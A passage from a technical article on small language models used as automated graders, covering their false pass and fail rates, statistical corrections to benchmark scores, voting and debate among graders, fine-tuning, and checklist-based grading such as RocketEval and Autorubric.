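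The HellaSwag scores suggest that some answers may have been mislabelled. Six graders from two families, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% when they could reason at length. Laddha and colleagues attribute these low scores to the common sense that HellaSwag requires, but a grader that is given the right option needs little of it. Another possible explanation is that the program that labelled the answers sometimes extracted the wrong option, in which case some verdicts counted as errors were correct.

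Answers that are partly right are harder to grade, even with a key. In *Climate Finance Bench* (Mankour, Chafai and colleagues, 2025), people labelled 330 answers about companies' climate reports as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Language models then graded the same answers, using the question and a reference answer. Llama 3.1 8B matched the human label on 179 answers (54%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 227 (69%). People had labelled 174 answers correct, so labelling every answer correct would have matched 53%.

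If "incomplete" counts as correct, the two graders perform about equally well, with 280 matches for Llama and 277 for Claude. Llama separated incorrect answers from the rest about as well as Claude did, but it was much worse at telling complete answers from those missing key details. Claude mostly erred by grading too strictly. It gave full marks to 18 of the 156 answers that people had marked incomplete or incorrect (12%) and denied full marks to 54 of the 174 they had marked correct (31%). The paper doesn't break down Llama's errors this way, so it is unknown whether Llama was mostly too strict or too lenient.

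### What leniency does to a benchmark

Benchmark scores are usually pass rates, so a grader's errors feed straight into them. In shorter notation, the pass-rate formula given earlier is

q = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)a,

where q is the observed pass rate, p the share of a model's answers that are correct, a the false pass rate and f the false fail rate. With the grader from the earlier worked table (f = 2%, a = 90%), a model that is right 60% of the time scores 94.8% and one that is right 70% of the time scores 95.6%. A model with no correct answers at all would score 90%.

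Random variation can easily hide the remaining difference of 0.8 points. On 1,000 questions with perfect grading, the difference between the two models is 4.7 times its standard error. With the lenient grader, it is only 0.8 times the standard error, so the weaker model will often score higher. Matching the certainty of perfect grading would take about 32 times as many questions.

At the rates implied for Phi-4 with an answer key, roughly a = 20% and f = 5.5%, the same two models would score 64.7% and 72.2%. Both scores are inaccurate, but the gap between them is still three quarters of the true gap.

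If a grader's error rates are the same for every model, a long enough test still puts the models in the right order. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) found this with short trivia questions and an answer key. Mistral 7B agreed only moderately with people on individual answers (66 on a chance-corrected scale where 100 is perfect), but its ranking of nine models correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's. Checking whether the answer contained the reference text ranked the models as well. The scores were less reliable than the rankings. Graders that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers could still give a model a score more than ten points away from the human one.

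The grader's error rates often differ between the models it grades, though. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time, and the grader passes 32% of the first model's wrong answers and 83% of the second's, the rates Zhou and colleagues found for a weak and a strong solver. If the grader also fails 2% of correct answers, the first model scores 71.6% and the second 92.0%. The second model would lead by about 20 points only because its mistakes are harder to spot.

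### Correcting the pass rate

If the two error rates are known, solving the equation for p gives the true accuracy:

p = (q − a) / (1 − f − a).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it when a language model does the grading. People label a sample of answers, and the researcher estimates a and f from that sample, then uses the formula to correct the pass rate on the rest. For the 60% model above, the formula gives (0.948 − 0.90) / 0.08 = 0.60.

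The correction magnifies errors when Youden's J, from the section on measuring graders, is small, because it divides by J. When J is 0.08, an error of one point in q becomes 12.5 points in p. With Phi-4's implied rates, J is about 0.75 and the same error becomes only 1.3 points. Errors in the estimated false pass rate can change p even more. With 50 labelled wrong answers, an estimate near 90% has a standard error of about 4 points. An estimate one standard error too low raises the corrected accuracy from 60% to 74%, and one too high lowers it to 15%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also notes that the margin of error can grow sharply when J is small.

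The formula fails at J = 0 because the grader passes correct and wrong answers equally often, so its pass rate carries no information about accuracy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore lists among the formula's assumptions that the grader is better than random guessing. Llama 3.2 3B technically meets that condition on JudgeBoard's algebra answers, but with a J of about 0.01 it is practically no better than guessing.

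Correcting the reported failure rate can't reveal missed failures when a grader reports none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied the monitoring of agents that carry out transactions for customers, and in one batch the grader reported no failures. If the grader's only fault is missing failures, the correction divides the reported failure rate by the share of failures it catches, so a rate of zero stays zero. Only human labels could show how many failures the grader had missed.

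It is tempting to estimate a and f once and reuse them for every new model. That works only if the grader treats all models' answers alike, and the results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that it doesn't. An alternative estimator called PPI++ starts from human labels on a sample of the new model's own answers:

p = (human pass rate on the sample) + λ × (grader's pass rate on all the other answers − grader's pass rate on the sample).

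The weight λ is chosen to reduce the variance. If the grader is useless, λ falls towards zero and the result is the human pass rate on the sample. This method is safer with a poor grader, but it needs new labels for each model. For the student-program feedback, *Beyond Consensus* fitted a regression to a small set of human labels and reduced the largest error in a model's estimated score to 1.2%. All of these methods correct the average score but can't identify which answers passed wrongly, so they don't help anyone who needs the verdict on a particular answer, for example to filter training data.

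### Longer reasoning and stricter instructions

A grader that can write more before its verdict can try to solve the question first. Laddha and colleagues compared limits of 10 and 8,192 tokens for the thirteen graders that could work under both. On maths, eight of the thirteen did better with the 10-token limit. Qwen2.5 3B dropped from 96.0% to 85.5% on GSM-Plus when it reasoned at length. Its new errors were concentrated on answers with partly correct working and a wrong result, where it followed the working and accepted the conclusion. On the general questions, eight graders did better with the long limit, and Qwen3 4B rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande.

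The answer key helps explain the result for maths. A grader that can see the right number only has to compare it with the answer's number, and writing more mainly increases the risk that the answer's argument will mislead it. Without a key, the grader has to do the calculation, so reasoning should help more. Bi and colleagues' results are mixed. Switching on Qwen3's reasoning mode raised the share of wrong answers the 8B model caught in number theory from 24% to 41%, but lowered the share the 4B model caught in counting and probability from 54% to 44%. Their ordinary mode already asked for a written evaluation, so they were comparing some reasoning with more reasoning.

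Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, report much larger gains. On reasoning questions, Qwen3 4B rose from 77.1% to 96.1% in reasoning mode, using about 2.5 times the computation. The 0.6B model stayed below 50% on difficult chat questions in either mode, worse than guessing. However, their graders chose the better of two answers, and could use any disagreement between the two to see where a mistake might be. A grader with a single answer can't do this, so the gains may not carry over. Wei and colleagues, whose checklist method is the subject of the next section, found that a small grader's own written analysis added little.

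Laddha and colleagues told five graders to be strict, asking them to act as "a highly critical academic reviewer". When the graders had ten tokens to respond, this changed their accuracy by less than 1.5 points. With long reasoning, it cut the accuracy of Phi-4-mini, a model of 3.8 billion parameters, from 87.6% to 75.7%, because the model began to reject correct answers. As expected, asking for leniency made a weak grader, Llama 3.1 8B, accept wrong answers with plausible reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6%.

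### Voting

Voting removes errors that graders make at random and independently. Suppose each of three independent graders passes 20% of wrong answers. A majority passes a wrong answer if at least two of them do, which happens with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%,

so voting halves the false pass rate. If each grader passes 90% of wrong answers, the same sum gives 97.2%. Majority voting makes a very lenient panel more lenient.

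Real graders also tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of K graders have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for panels made of copies of one Qwen3 model. At 0.95, three votes are worth 1.03 independent votes, and no number of extra copies can bring the total above 1.05. Panels of the stronger MiniMax models had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71, which makes three votes worth about 1.25.

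Mixing models helped little in SLMJury. Laddha and colleagues formed all ten possible panels of three from their five best graders. The best panel scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4 alone, and the worst scored 88.82%. If some of the labels are wrong, as the HellaSwag results suggest, some of the verdicts counted as shared errors may be correct.

A panel of lenient graders does better when a minority can reject an answer. If any of three independent graders can fail an answer, a false pass rate of 90% falls to 0.9³ ≈ 73%, while a false fail rate of 2% rises to about 6%. *Beyond Consensus* found that a minority veto reduced leniency more than majority voting did, but accuracy remained limited because individual graders caught so few invalid answers.

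### Why two studies disagree about debate

In a debate, several graders read one another's evaluations and may revise their verdicts before a final vote. Bi and colleagues gave copies of a model different instructions, such as to reason deductively or to verify every step. For Qwen3 14B, debate raised the share of wrong answers caught from 34% to 59% in algebra, from 37% to 87% in number theory and from 51% to 85% in counting and probability. The debating copies still passed at least 95% of the correct answers, and their overall accuracy matched or beat that of the best single large grader in all three branches.

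Laddha and colleagues found that debate lowered accuracy in every configuration they compared with single graders. Three copies of Qwen3 4B scored 87.0% after debating, against 87.8% for one copy alone. A mixed panel of three small models scored 84.5%, 3.3 points below its best member. The Qwen3 4B panel lost accuracy on cases where the graders disagreed at first. In 35–40% of those cases, a correct grader changed its verdict in response to the others.

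The reference answer is the most likely reason for the disagreement. Without one, a grader that accounts for the April start date in the lease question can supply the calculation the others left out, and they can check it. With one, every grader already has the reference answer of 7,875. Laddha and colleagues also instructed the graders to ignore the working, so they have little to exchange beyond their verdicts. Single graders in SLMJury also began with high accuracy, so debate had few wrong verdicts to correct and more right ones to overturn.

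Other differences could contribute. SLMJury's debaters had at most 4 billion parameters, and the copies differed only in how randomly they chose their words. JudgeBoard's gains were largely confined to Qwen3. With Gemma 3 12B, debate lowered the share of wrong number theory answers caught from 57% to 41%, and Phi-4 got worse in two of the three branches. Bi and colleagues compared their debates with single graders, so their results don't separate the effect of the discussion from the effects of the varied instructions and the vote. Running the same debate with and without a key would settle the main question, but nobody has done so yet. For now, debate is worth trying with a Qwen3 grader that has no key, but it wastes computation when a grader has one.

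### Fine-tuning

The small graders discussed so far are general-purpose models, but training one on human marks for a particular task can change how well it grades. In *More Human, More Efficient*, Wang and Lee (2026) wrote 97 questions about the website of the Singapore Prison Service and collected answers from seven small models. Human annotators scored each answer from −2 to 2 on six criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to reproduce those scores, using reworded prompts and reordered inputs to enlarge the small data set.

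Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, correcting for chance and counting large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The trained model, which is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, scored 0.58. The best commercial model, GPT-5 mini, scored 0.25, and the larger GPT-5.2 scored 0.21. Without the rewording and reordering, the trained model scored at most 0.44.

The comparison favours the trained model in two ways. Wang and Lee split the data into training and test sets after making the altered copies, so versions of the same answer could appear in both. The trained model was also trained on these annotators' use of the scale, while the commercial models had only written definitions and, in some runs, a few examples. Someone who has to grade thousands of similar answers may want that adaptation.

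To judge criteria such as clarity and conciseness, a grader mostly needs to learn how strictly the annotators mark, but to judge the lease answer it would also have to do the calculation. Wang and Lee didn't test pass/fail verdicts on calculations, so their result doesn't show whether training a 1.7-billion-parameter model would stop it from passing that answer.

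## How checklist grading works, step by step

Longer reasoning, stricter instructions and voting all leave a small grader to find the right answer by itself. In checklist grading, a strong model or a human expert works through each question once and writes a few yes/no items about what a good answer contains. The small grader then answers those items for each answer it grades. If a developer tests a thousand versions of a model on the same questions, the small grader can reuse the same checklists for every version.

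RocketEval, which Wei and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, is useful to follow in detail because they first worked out what small graders lacked and then designed the steps to supply it. However, they aimed to predict which answers people prefer, not which are correct.

### Why a small grader's own analysis adds so little

Wei and colleagues began with ordinary grading on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 requests from real users. Each grader scored answers from several models, and the researchers turned the scores into wins, losses and ties between pairs of answers. With three possible outcomes, a grader guessing at random would agree with another grader about a third of the time.

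The grader scored answers in three ways. It either gave a score straight away, first wrote its own analysis of the answer's strengths and weaknesses, or first read GPT-4o's analysis of the same answer. The table shows how often the results agreed with those of GPT-4o and of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Grader | Agreement with GPT-4o: score only | Own analysis | GPT-4o's analysis | Agreement with Claude: own analysis | GPT-4o's analysis |
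|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 40.1% | 36.4% | 70.3% | 36.4% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 43.1% | 45.0% | 76.6% | 45.3% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.7% | 48.4% | 74.0% | 49.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.2% | 59.3% | 74.9% | 62.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2 72B | 61.0% | 61.4% | 74.0% | 62.3% | 62.9% |

When the graders wrote their own analysis, agreement with GPT-4o changed by at most about two points for four of them and fell slightly for the smallest. When the smallest grader read GPT-4o's analysis, its agreement nearly doubled, from 36.4% to 70.3%.

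That jump is partly circular. The analysis shows whether GPT-4o judged the answer favourably, so a grader can match GPT-4o's score just by turning that review into a number. Agreement with Claude is a fairer check. Given the analysis, the smallest grader, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose to 58.2% agreement with Claude, compared with 60.7% for GPT-4o. This small model could therefore replace GPT-4o almost completely, but it was reproducing GPT-4o's judgements, including any mistakes.

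This isn't a practical way to grade, because GPT-4o has to analyse every answer and might as well score it too. But part of any analysis, such as which figures a right answer must contain, depends only on the question. A strong model can write that part once for use with every answer to that question.

Wei and colleagues also looked at why the small models' own analyses were poor. They treated an analysis as a series of small judgements and asked the graders to answer yes or no to each of WildBench's checklist items. When they sampled each answer three times, Qwen2 1.5B contradicted itself on more than half of the items. Three tosses of a fair coin give a mixed result 75% of the time, so the model's answers on many items must have been close to random.

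Earlier answers also influenced later ones. The researchers asked each grader the checklist items in a single conversation and filled in the earlier answers themselves, all yes in one run and all no in the other. The more answers they filled in, the more often the grader's next answer differed between the two runs. Smaller models were affected more than larger ones, and Qwen2 models more than Llama 3 models. A written analysis has the same weakness, because each sentence builds on the ones before it and an early mistake can affect the final score.

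### The RocketEval procedure

First, GPT-4o receives the user's request, any earlier conversation and a reference response, and writes a checklist of five to ten yes/no items. Wei and colleagues wanted the items to be relevant to the request, to separate good answers from bad ones, and to be independent of one another. In one of their examples, a user asks for the date of the 15th day after Christmas in 2024, with step-by-step thinking and a reply in a data format called JSON. The items check whether the response provides a detailed analysis, is in JSON, and includes the answer "Jan 9 2025".

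Second, the small grader answers the items one at a time. Each request contains the conversation, the answer to grade and a single item, and the instructions allow only "yes" or "no" as a reply. The small grader doesn't receive the reference response, so whatever it needs to know has to be in the item. Sending the items separately keeps the grader's reply to one from influencing its reply to the next. It also multiplies the number of requests, but all the text before the item is the same in each, so the server can process that text once and reuse the result.

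Third, a program reads how strongly the grader leaned towards yes. RocketEval uses the probabilities that the model gave to the two permitted replies:

item score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other words, the item score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. When the model is almost undecided, the score is near 0.5. Recording only "yes" would make that reply indistinguishable from a confident one.

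Fourth, the program averages the item scores. Wei and colleagues describe the result as the arithmetic mean, but their printed formula adds the scores without dividing by the number of items. The sum and the mean rank two answers to the same question in the same order. Across a whole benchmark they can give different results, because summing can make a question with ten items count twice as much as one with five. Anyone rebuilding the method should therefore divide by the number of items.

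The last step is optional and requires some answers that already have marks, either from people or from a strong model. For each question, a statistical model made of many randomised decision trees learns to predict those marks from the item scores. The final score is

(1 − α) × mean item score + α × predicted mark,

where α says how far to trust the prediction. It depends on how well the known marks cover the scale:

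α = (ε − D) / ε

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of marks is from an even spread, and ε is the largest value that D can take. If every answer received the same mark, the marks don't distinguish between answers, D equals ε and α is 0. If the marks are evenly spread, α is 1. On a ten-point scale with half the marks at 3 and half at 8, D is ln 5 ≈ 1.61 and ε is ln 10 ≈ 2.30, so α is about 0.30 and the plain mean still gets most of the weight.

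### A checklist for the lease question

The three lease items sketched earlier need only a little more precision, and the reference answer supplies their figures. The items should allow small rounding differences and correct extra information, because even the strict guidelines that Krumdick and colleagues gave their annotators allow both.

| Item | What the invented answer says | Result |
|---|---|---|
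| Does the answer spread the $21,000 of payments evenly over the two years, as $10,500 a year or $875 a month? | $10,500 a year | Yes |
| Does the answer state a lease expense of $7,875 for the year ended 31 December 2023? | $10,500 | No |
| Does the answer state an accrued expense of $4,875 at 31 December 2023? | $7,500 | No |

The first item allows a monthly figure because a correct answer can divide 21,000 by 24 months and multiply the resulting 875 by nine without ever mentioning 10,500. The list has no item on whether the answer calls telephones low-value assets, because the experts' solution to this part doesn't mention it. The first question in the pair had already covered it. A good way to test the items is to grade the reference answer with them, and any item marked "no" needs rewriting.

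RocketEval converts the three replies into numbers. Suppose the small grader's item scores for the invented answer are 0.97, 0.20 and 0.12. Their mean is 0.43, while an answer that matches the reference might score about 0.95. The items aren't independent, because the accrual follows from the expense. One mistake therefore fails two of the three items and lowers the mean twice. When the result has to be a pass or a fail, a different rule for combining the items avoids counting the mistake twice.

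The small grader's task is now much easier. For the second item, it only has to find the answer's 2023 expense and compare it with 7,875. If the lease had started on 1 January, the item writer would have asked for an expense of 10,500 and an accrual of 7,500, and the same comparison would have passed the same answer. The grader can give the right verdict on both leases without being able to tell them apart, because the person or model that wrote the items has already done that.

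### Items that carry the answer and items that hand the problem back

The lease checklist works only because its items contain the figures. A different writer might cover the same ground like this:

| Item with the answer in it | Item that hands the problem back |
|---|---|
| Does the answer spread the $21,000 evenly, as $10,500 a year or $875 a month? | Does the answer apply IFRS 16 properly? |
| Does the answer state a 2023 expense of $7,875? | Is the 2023 expense correct? |
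| Does the answer state an accrued expense of $4,875? | Does the answer calculate the accrual correctly? |

A grader has to solve the problem again to answer "Is the 2023 expense correct?" A small grader that would have wrongly passed the whole answer will probably answer yes to all three items in the right-hand column. Three wrong ticks are arguably worse than one wrong verdict, because they look like a thorough check.

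Some items fall in between, such as "Does the answer account for the lease starting in April?" This item points the grader to the start date, which the invented answer overlooks, so the grader no longer has to spot it. This kind of item can catch an omission but not a miscalculation, because an answer that mentions April and then charges ten months instead of nine would also get a yes.

RocketEval instructs GPT-4o to write checklist items that include the necessary content, such as correct counts and values, and gives "Is this response's answer correct?" as an example of what to avoid. GPT-4o followed these instructions only in part. One WildBench request concerns a thin-walled cylinder, 300 mm across with a 2 mm wall, under an internal pressure of 5 MPa. Two of the seven checklist items for this request state the required stresses, −5 MPa and 375 MPa. Others ask whether the response "correctly"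 calculates the volumetric strain or applies the principle correctly to find the tangential strain. These items don't give either value, so a small grader has to work them out or guess.

When Wei and colleagues fitted weights for this question, the two items with the stresses received 0.296 and 0.272, or 57% of the total, although equal weighting would have given each one 0.143. The item on the volumetric strain received 0.059. These weights fit the idea that items that state the answer are more useful to a small grader, but this is only one example. The item on the inner radius also states its value, 150 mm, but received only 0.069. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the step being so easy that few answers contain a mistake there.

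Items that contain the answer also carry over the item writer's mistakes. A writer who relied on the faulty MT-Bench reference for the triangle might ask "Does the answer give an area of 0?", and every correct answer would fail that item. Someone has to check the items, but only once per question, and testing them on a few answers already known to be right or wrong will expose most of the bad items.

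### Where the items come from

RocketEval's writer works from the request and a reference response. Zhou and Tan (2026) call this direct generation and describe four other approaches in *AutoChecklist*, a software library of ten published checklist methods. A contrastive writer collects good and bad answers to a question, then identifies how they differ. For the lease question, comparing the invented answer with the experts' solution would reveal the nine months as a difference.

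The other three approaches produce one list for a whole set of questions. A writer can break broad qualities chosen by experts into specific items, generalise from reviewers' comments on past answers, or draw items from recordings of people thinking aloud while they evaluate. A shared list saves work, but it can't include the figure 7,875, which applies to only one question. Shared lists therefore suit qualities every answer should have, such as clear structure, rather than the correctness of a calculation.

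Before anyone uses a list, the library can also merge redundant items, remove ones that are too general or too specific, and test whether a language model can apply each item.

Experts can write items too. Baziotis describes in *Criteria-Eval* how the company Samaya tests its question-answering system for financial analysts. Finance professionals choose a cutoff date, use only information published by then, and decide what the answer should cover. They research the answer in company filings and other authoritative sources, and write each requirement as a full sentence with its source. They may not use AI tools. The items state facts outright, for example that CVS Health reported adjusted earnings of $1.83 per share for the second quarter of 2024. A typical question has about 20 items, and a language model checks them one at a time. An answer fails an item if the fact is missing, wrong, ambiguous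 or incomplete.

Experts' checklists for the same open-ended question can differ a great deal. To measure this, Samaya's team wrote answers that met every item on one expert's checklist, then graded them with a second expert's checklist. On average, the answers met only about 29% of the second list. Baziotis says that experts mostly share the core items, such as headline figures, and differ on many smaller details. A low score on such a question may therefore mean only that the answer made different but reasonable choices. This is much less likely for the lease question, since two accountants should arrive at the same expense and accrual.

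### What RocketEval achieved

Wei and colleagues compared their method with people's choices between pairs of answers on MT-Bench. They also tested a generic checklist with the same six items for every question, covering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. The table shows how well some of the thirteen small graders agreed with people when the item scores were combined as a plain mean.

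| Grader | Own analysis, then a score | Six fixed items | Items for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 57.8% | 53.1% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.6% | 46.9% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.7% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 37.9% | 43.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.1% | 46.5% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.6% | 36.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.9% | 40.8% | 54.3% |

Two people agreed with each other 64.7% of the time and GPT-4o agreed with people 66.6% of the time, so the best small graders came close to the practical limit. The smallest models had the most room to improve. For example, Qwen2.5 1.5B rose from slightly below chance to 60.7%.

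The effect of a checklist depends heavily on its items. The fixed checklist lowered agreement for six of the thirteen graders, including all four with 7 billion parameters or more, and raised it for the other seven. An item like "Is the answer accurate?" doesn't help a grader that couldn't already judge accuracy. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the fixed items account for about half of the improvement, and the switch to question-specific items accounts for the rest. Some very small models apparently struggle to produce a sensible score from 1 to 10 and do better with any set of yes/no questions.

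Using probabilities instead of plain replies also helped the weakest graders most. When Wei and colleagues recorded only "yes" or "no", Qwen2.5 1.5B fell from 60.7% to 46.3% and Llama 3 8B from 63.8% to 57.5%, while Mistral Nemo lost less than a point. A likely reason is that with only five to ten plain replies per answer, two answers often get the same total, which counts as a tie even if people clearly preferred one. Totals based on probabilities nearly always differ slightly. That advantage may not carry over to pass/fail grading, which doesn't require separating two answers that both pass.

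Putting all the items into one conversation, which let the grader read its earlier replies, did less harm than expected from the diagnosis. Qwen2.5 1.5B lost five points, and Qwen2 7B gained slightly.

Llama 3.2 1B hardly improved, although Qwen2.5 0.5B, which is half its size, reached 54.3%. In a separate test, the researchers ranked twelve models by their average WildBench scores and compared the result with a ranking based on human votes. Llama 3.2 1B's ranking had a correlation of −0.36 with the human one, which means that it tended to put worse models first. Fitting the item scores to known marks raised the correlation to 0.85, because a fitted predictor can use replies that are consistently reversed. Without known marks, the reversal would have gone unnoticed. Size alone is a poor guide to whether a model can follow a checklist, so each grader needs its own test.

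Most other graders ranked the models well. Gemma 2 2B reached a correlation of 0.965, compared with 0.818 when it wrote its own analysis and 0.979 for GPT-4o. But the researchers chose the twelve models for their clearly separated human ratings, and averages over 1,024 requests hide many wrong verdicts on single answers. The agreement figures for individual pairs are better measures of how well the method judges one answer.

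All of these results are about preference, and RocketEval's items cover format and level of detail as well as facts. In the Christmas example, a reply in perfect JSON with a detailed analysis and the wrong date meets two of the three items. That score may fairly predict how much a user would like the reply, but an examiner would give it no credit. The results show that small graders can use information from a stronger model, but not how often they would catch a wrong calculation.

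The graders also all date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models of similar size answer yes/no items far more accurately, as the comparison between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B showed, and fewer of these newer models would probably contradict themselves on half of the items. A better small grader also has less to gain from someone else's analysis on questions it can answer itself.

### What it costs

Wei and colleagues estimated the cost of grading all 1,024 WildBench requests repeatedly, as a developer would when comparing many versions of a model. In their estimate, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini grade the usual way, with a written analysis, and the open models use checklists.

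| Grader | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $34.00 | $340 | $3,400 |
| GPT-4o mini | $2.00 | $20 | $200 |
| Llama 3 70B, with checklists | $15.10 | $125 | $1,224 |
| Llama 3 8B, with checklists | $3.55 | $9.72 | $71 |
| Gemma 2 2B, with checklists | $3.12 | $5.35 | $28 |

Having GPT-4o write all the checklists costs $2.87, a little less than one grading run with GPT-4o. After that, a grading run with Llama 3 8B takes 685 seconds on a graphics card that rents for $0.36 an hour, so each run costs about 7 cents. Over 1,000 runs, the total cost, including the checklists, is $71, compared with $3,400 for grading with GPT-4o, a saving of 98%.

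The saving is much smaller when compared with a cheap commercial model. GPT-4o mini costs 20 cents a run and needs no checklists, so Llama 3 8B becomes cheaper only after about 22 runs, and over 1,000 runs it costs roughly a third as much. Someone who plans to grade a benchmark only a few times has little financial reason to set up an open model. Prices have changed since 2024, but checklist grading still has a fixed cost for writing the items and a small cost for each run.

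The fixed cost also depends on who writes the items. Generating 1,024 checklists with GPT-4o cost $2.87, less than a third of a cent each. Baziotis reports that Samaya's experts spent more than 8,000 hours on 3,000 questions, which comes to at least two and a half hours per question, though some questions have lists from several experts. Expert-written items are by far the most expensive part of grading, so choosing a cheap grader saves comparatively little. They make sense for questions that a developer will use for a long time. A cheaper compromise is to have a strong model draft the items from a verified answer and have a person correct them.

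### Earlier checklists and current practice

The idea came from software testing. In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed testing language systems against a checklist of specific abilities instead of one overall accuracy figure. Later researchers adapted the idea to grade single texts rather than test a model.

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses checklist items written for qualities of writing rather than for particular questions. People choose a quality such as fluency, divide it into parts such as grammar and readability, and write a first set of items, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" GPT-4o then adds variations and more detailed versions, and filters out items that are redundant or belong to a different quality. The researchers left the choice of parts to people because models tended to mix up qualities such as coherence and fluency. The grader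 answers several items in one request, and the score is the share of yes answers.

On a set of news summaries, CheckEval raised the correlation between Llama 3.1 8B's scores and human ratings from 0.24 to 0.41, compared with asking for a score from 1 to 5. For Gemma 2 9B the correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.43, but asking the model to explain its score did better, at 0.49. CheckEval uses the same items for every text, as did RocketEval's fixed checklist, which performed poorly. The results probably differ because a grader can check spelling or grammar by reading the text, without solving anything, whereas RocketEval's fixed items covered accuracy and helpfulness in general.

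Two other methods from the same period switched to writing separate items for each request. TICK has a language model write the items from the request, without a reference answer, and reports the share that the answer meets. Zhou and Tan tested their version on 100 pairs of answers, with GPT-5 mini writing the items and GPT-5 checking them. The answer that people preferred scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. Both models are strong, so the test doesn't show how a small grader would perform with such a list. For the lease question, the model writing TICK's items would also have to solve the problem itself before it could put 7,875 into an item.

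WildBench has checklists that people revised by hand, but its grader, GPT-4o, uses the whole list as guidance and then gives one overall score. The version of the prompt that Wei and colleagues used instructs the grader not to limit its assessment to the list. That suits a strong grader, which may notice problems the list leaves out. RocketEval adopted WildBench's idea of a checklist for each request, but its small grader assesses only the items on the list.

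Recent tools use much of this design. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source framework that sends each criterion to the grader in a separate request, so that the judgement on one doesn't affect the next. The grader replies that the answer meets the criterion, that it doesn't, or that it cannot tell, and must add a short reason citing evidence from the answer, whereas RocketEval gives only probabilities. The reasons make it easier to find a faulty item or a careless reply, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a model's explanation is a justification after the fact and doesn't replace human review.

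Criteria in Autorubric can also have negative weights, which deduct points for specific faults. If at least one criterion has a positive weight, the score is

(total weight of all the criteria that apply, with penalties counted as negative) / (sum of the positive weights),

and the program raises any result below 0 to 0. Suppose the three lease items have weights of 1, 2 and 2. A fourth criterion, with a weight of −2, asks whether the answer records the future lease payments as a liability, which the simplified treatment avoids. The invented answer meets only the first item and scores 1/5 = 0.2. An answer with all the right figures that also records the liability scores (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. Without the fourth criterion it would get full marks, because the other items ask only whether the right figures are there and not whether the answer adds something false.

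When the grader replies "cannot tell", the framework can leave the criterion out of the score, count it as zero, give partial credit or treat it as a failure. If the grader can't tell whether the invented lease answer has the right accrual and the program leaves that item out, the score rises from 1/5 to 1/3 only because the grader was unsure. Samaya's stricter rule is safer for a figure that every correct answer must state, so an unclear accrual should fail the item.

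Finally, the framework can show the grader a few answers with their correct verdicts before it starts, with a balance of passes and fails so that the grader isn't biased toward passing. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on students' answers to university chemistry questions. Gemini 3 Flash, an inexpensive Google model, gave the correct verdict on 78.0% of checklist items without examples and 80.7% with five. The examples corrected 54 of the 819 verdicts and made 32 others wrong.

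## How reliably a small model checks a single item

When a checklist contains the right figures, a small grader no longer has to solve the question, but it still has to read the answer and decide whether each item holds. The resulting grade can't be more reliable than those yes/no verdicts.

Peng and colleagues built their benchmark, RuVerBench (June 2026), to test this step alone. Each of its 2,458 cases pairs a model's output with one item and a human label for whether the output meets that item. The outputs are research reports, averaging about 7,100 tokens, and coding agents' records, averaging about 49,400 tokens and including messages, tool calls and results. A hired team and an internal group each labelled every case separately, and the researchers settled disagreements by going back to the evidence.

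The table shows balanced accuracy, averaged over four types of item.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.2 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

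Qwen3.5-9B scores within 7 points of the best grader on reports but trails it by 18 on coding records. Even a score of 88 means roughly one wrong verdict in eight, and the more items an answer has to pass, the more likely it is that at least one verdict is wrong.

The human figures are probably a little too high. The final labels came from the same two groups of annotators, so a mistake that both groups made counts as correct.

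Llama 3.1 8B did no better than guessing on reports, but poor comprehension may not be the only reason. It was the only grader that ran without a reasoning mode, and the researchers replaced any reply their program couldn't interpret with a random verdict. A model that often broke the required format would score close to 50 even if it understood the report.

The coding scores are also less precise than they look, because only 145 of the 843 coding cases are labeled "no". If these cases are spread evenly across the types of item, the two smallest types have about 16 each, and one wrong verdict on one of them moves the score for its type by about 3 points.

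### What makes an item hard

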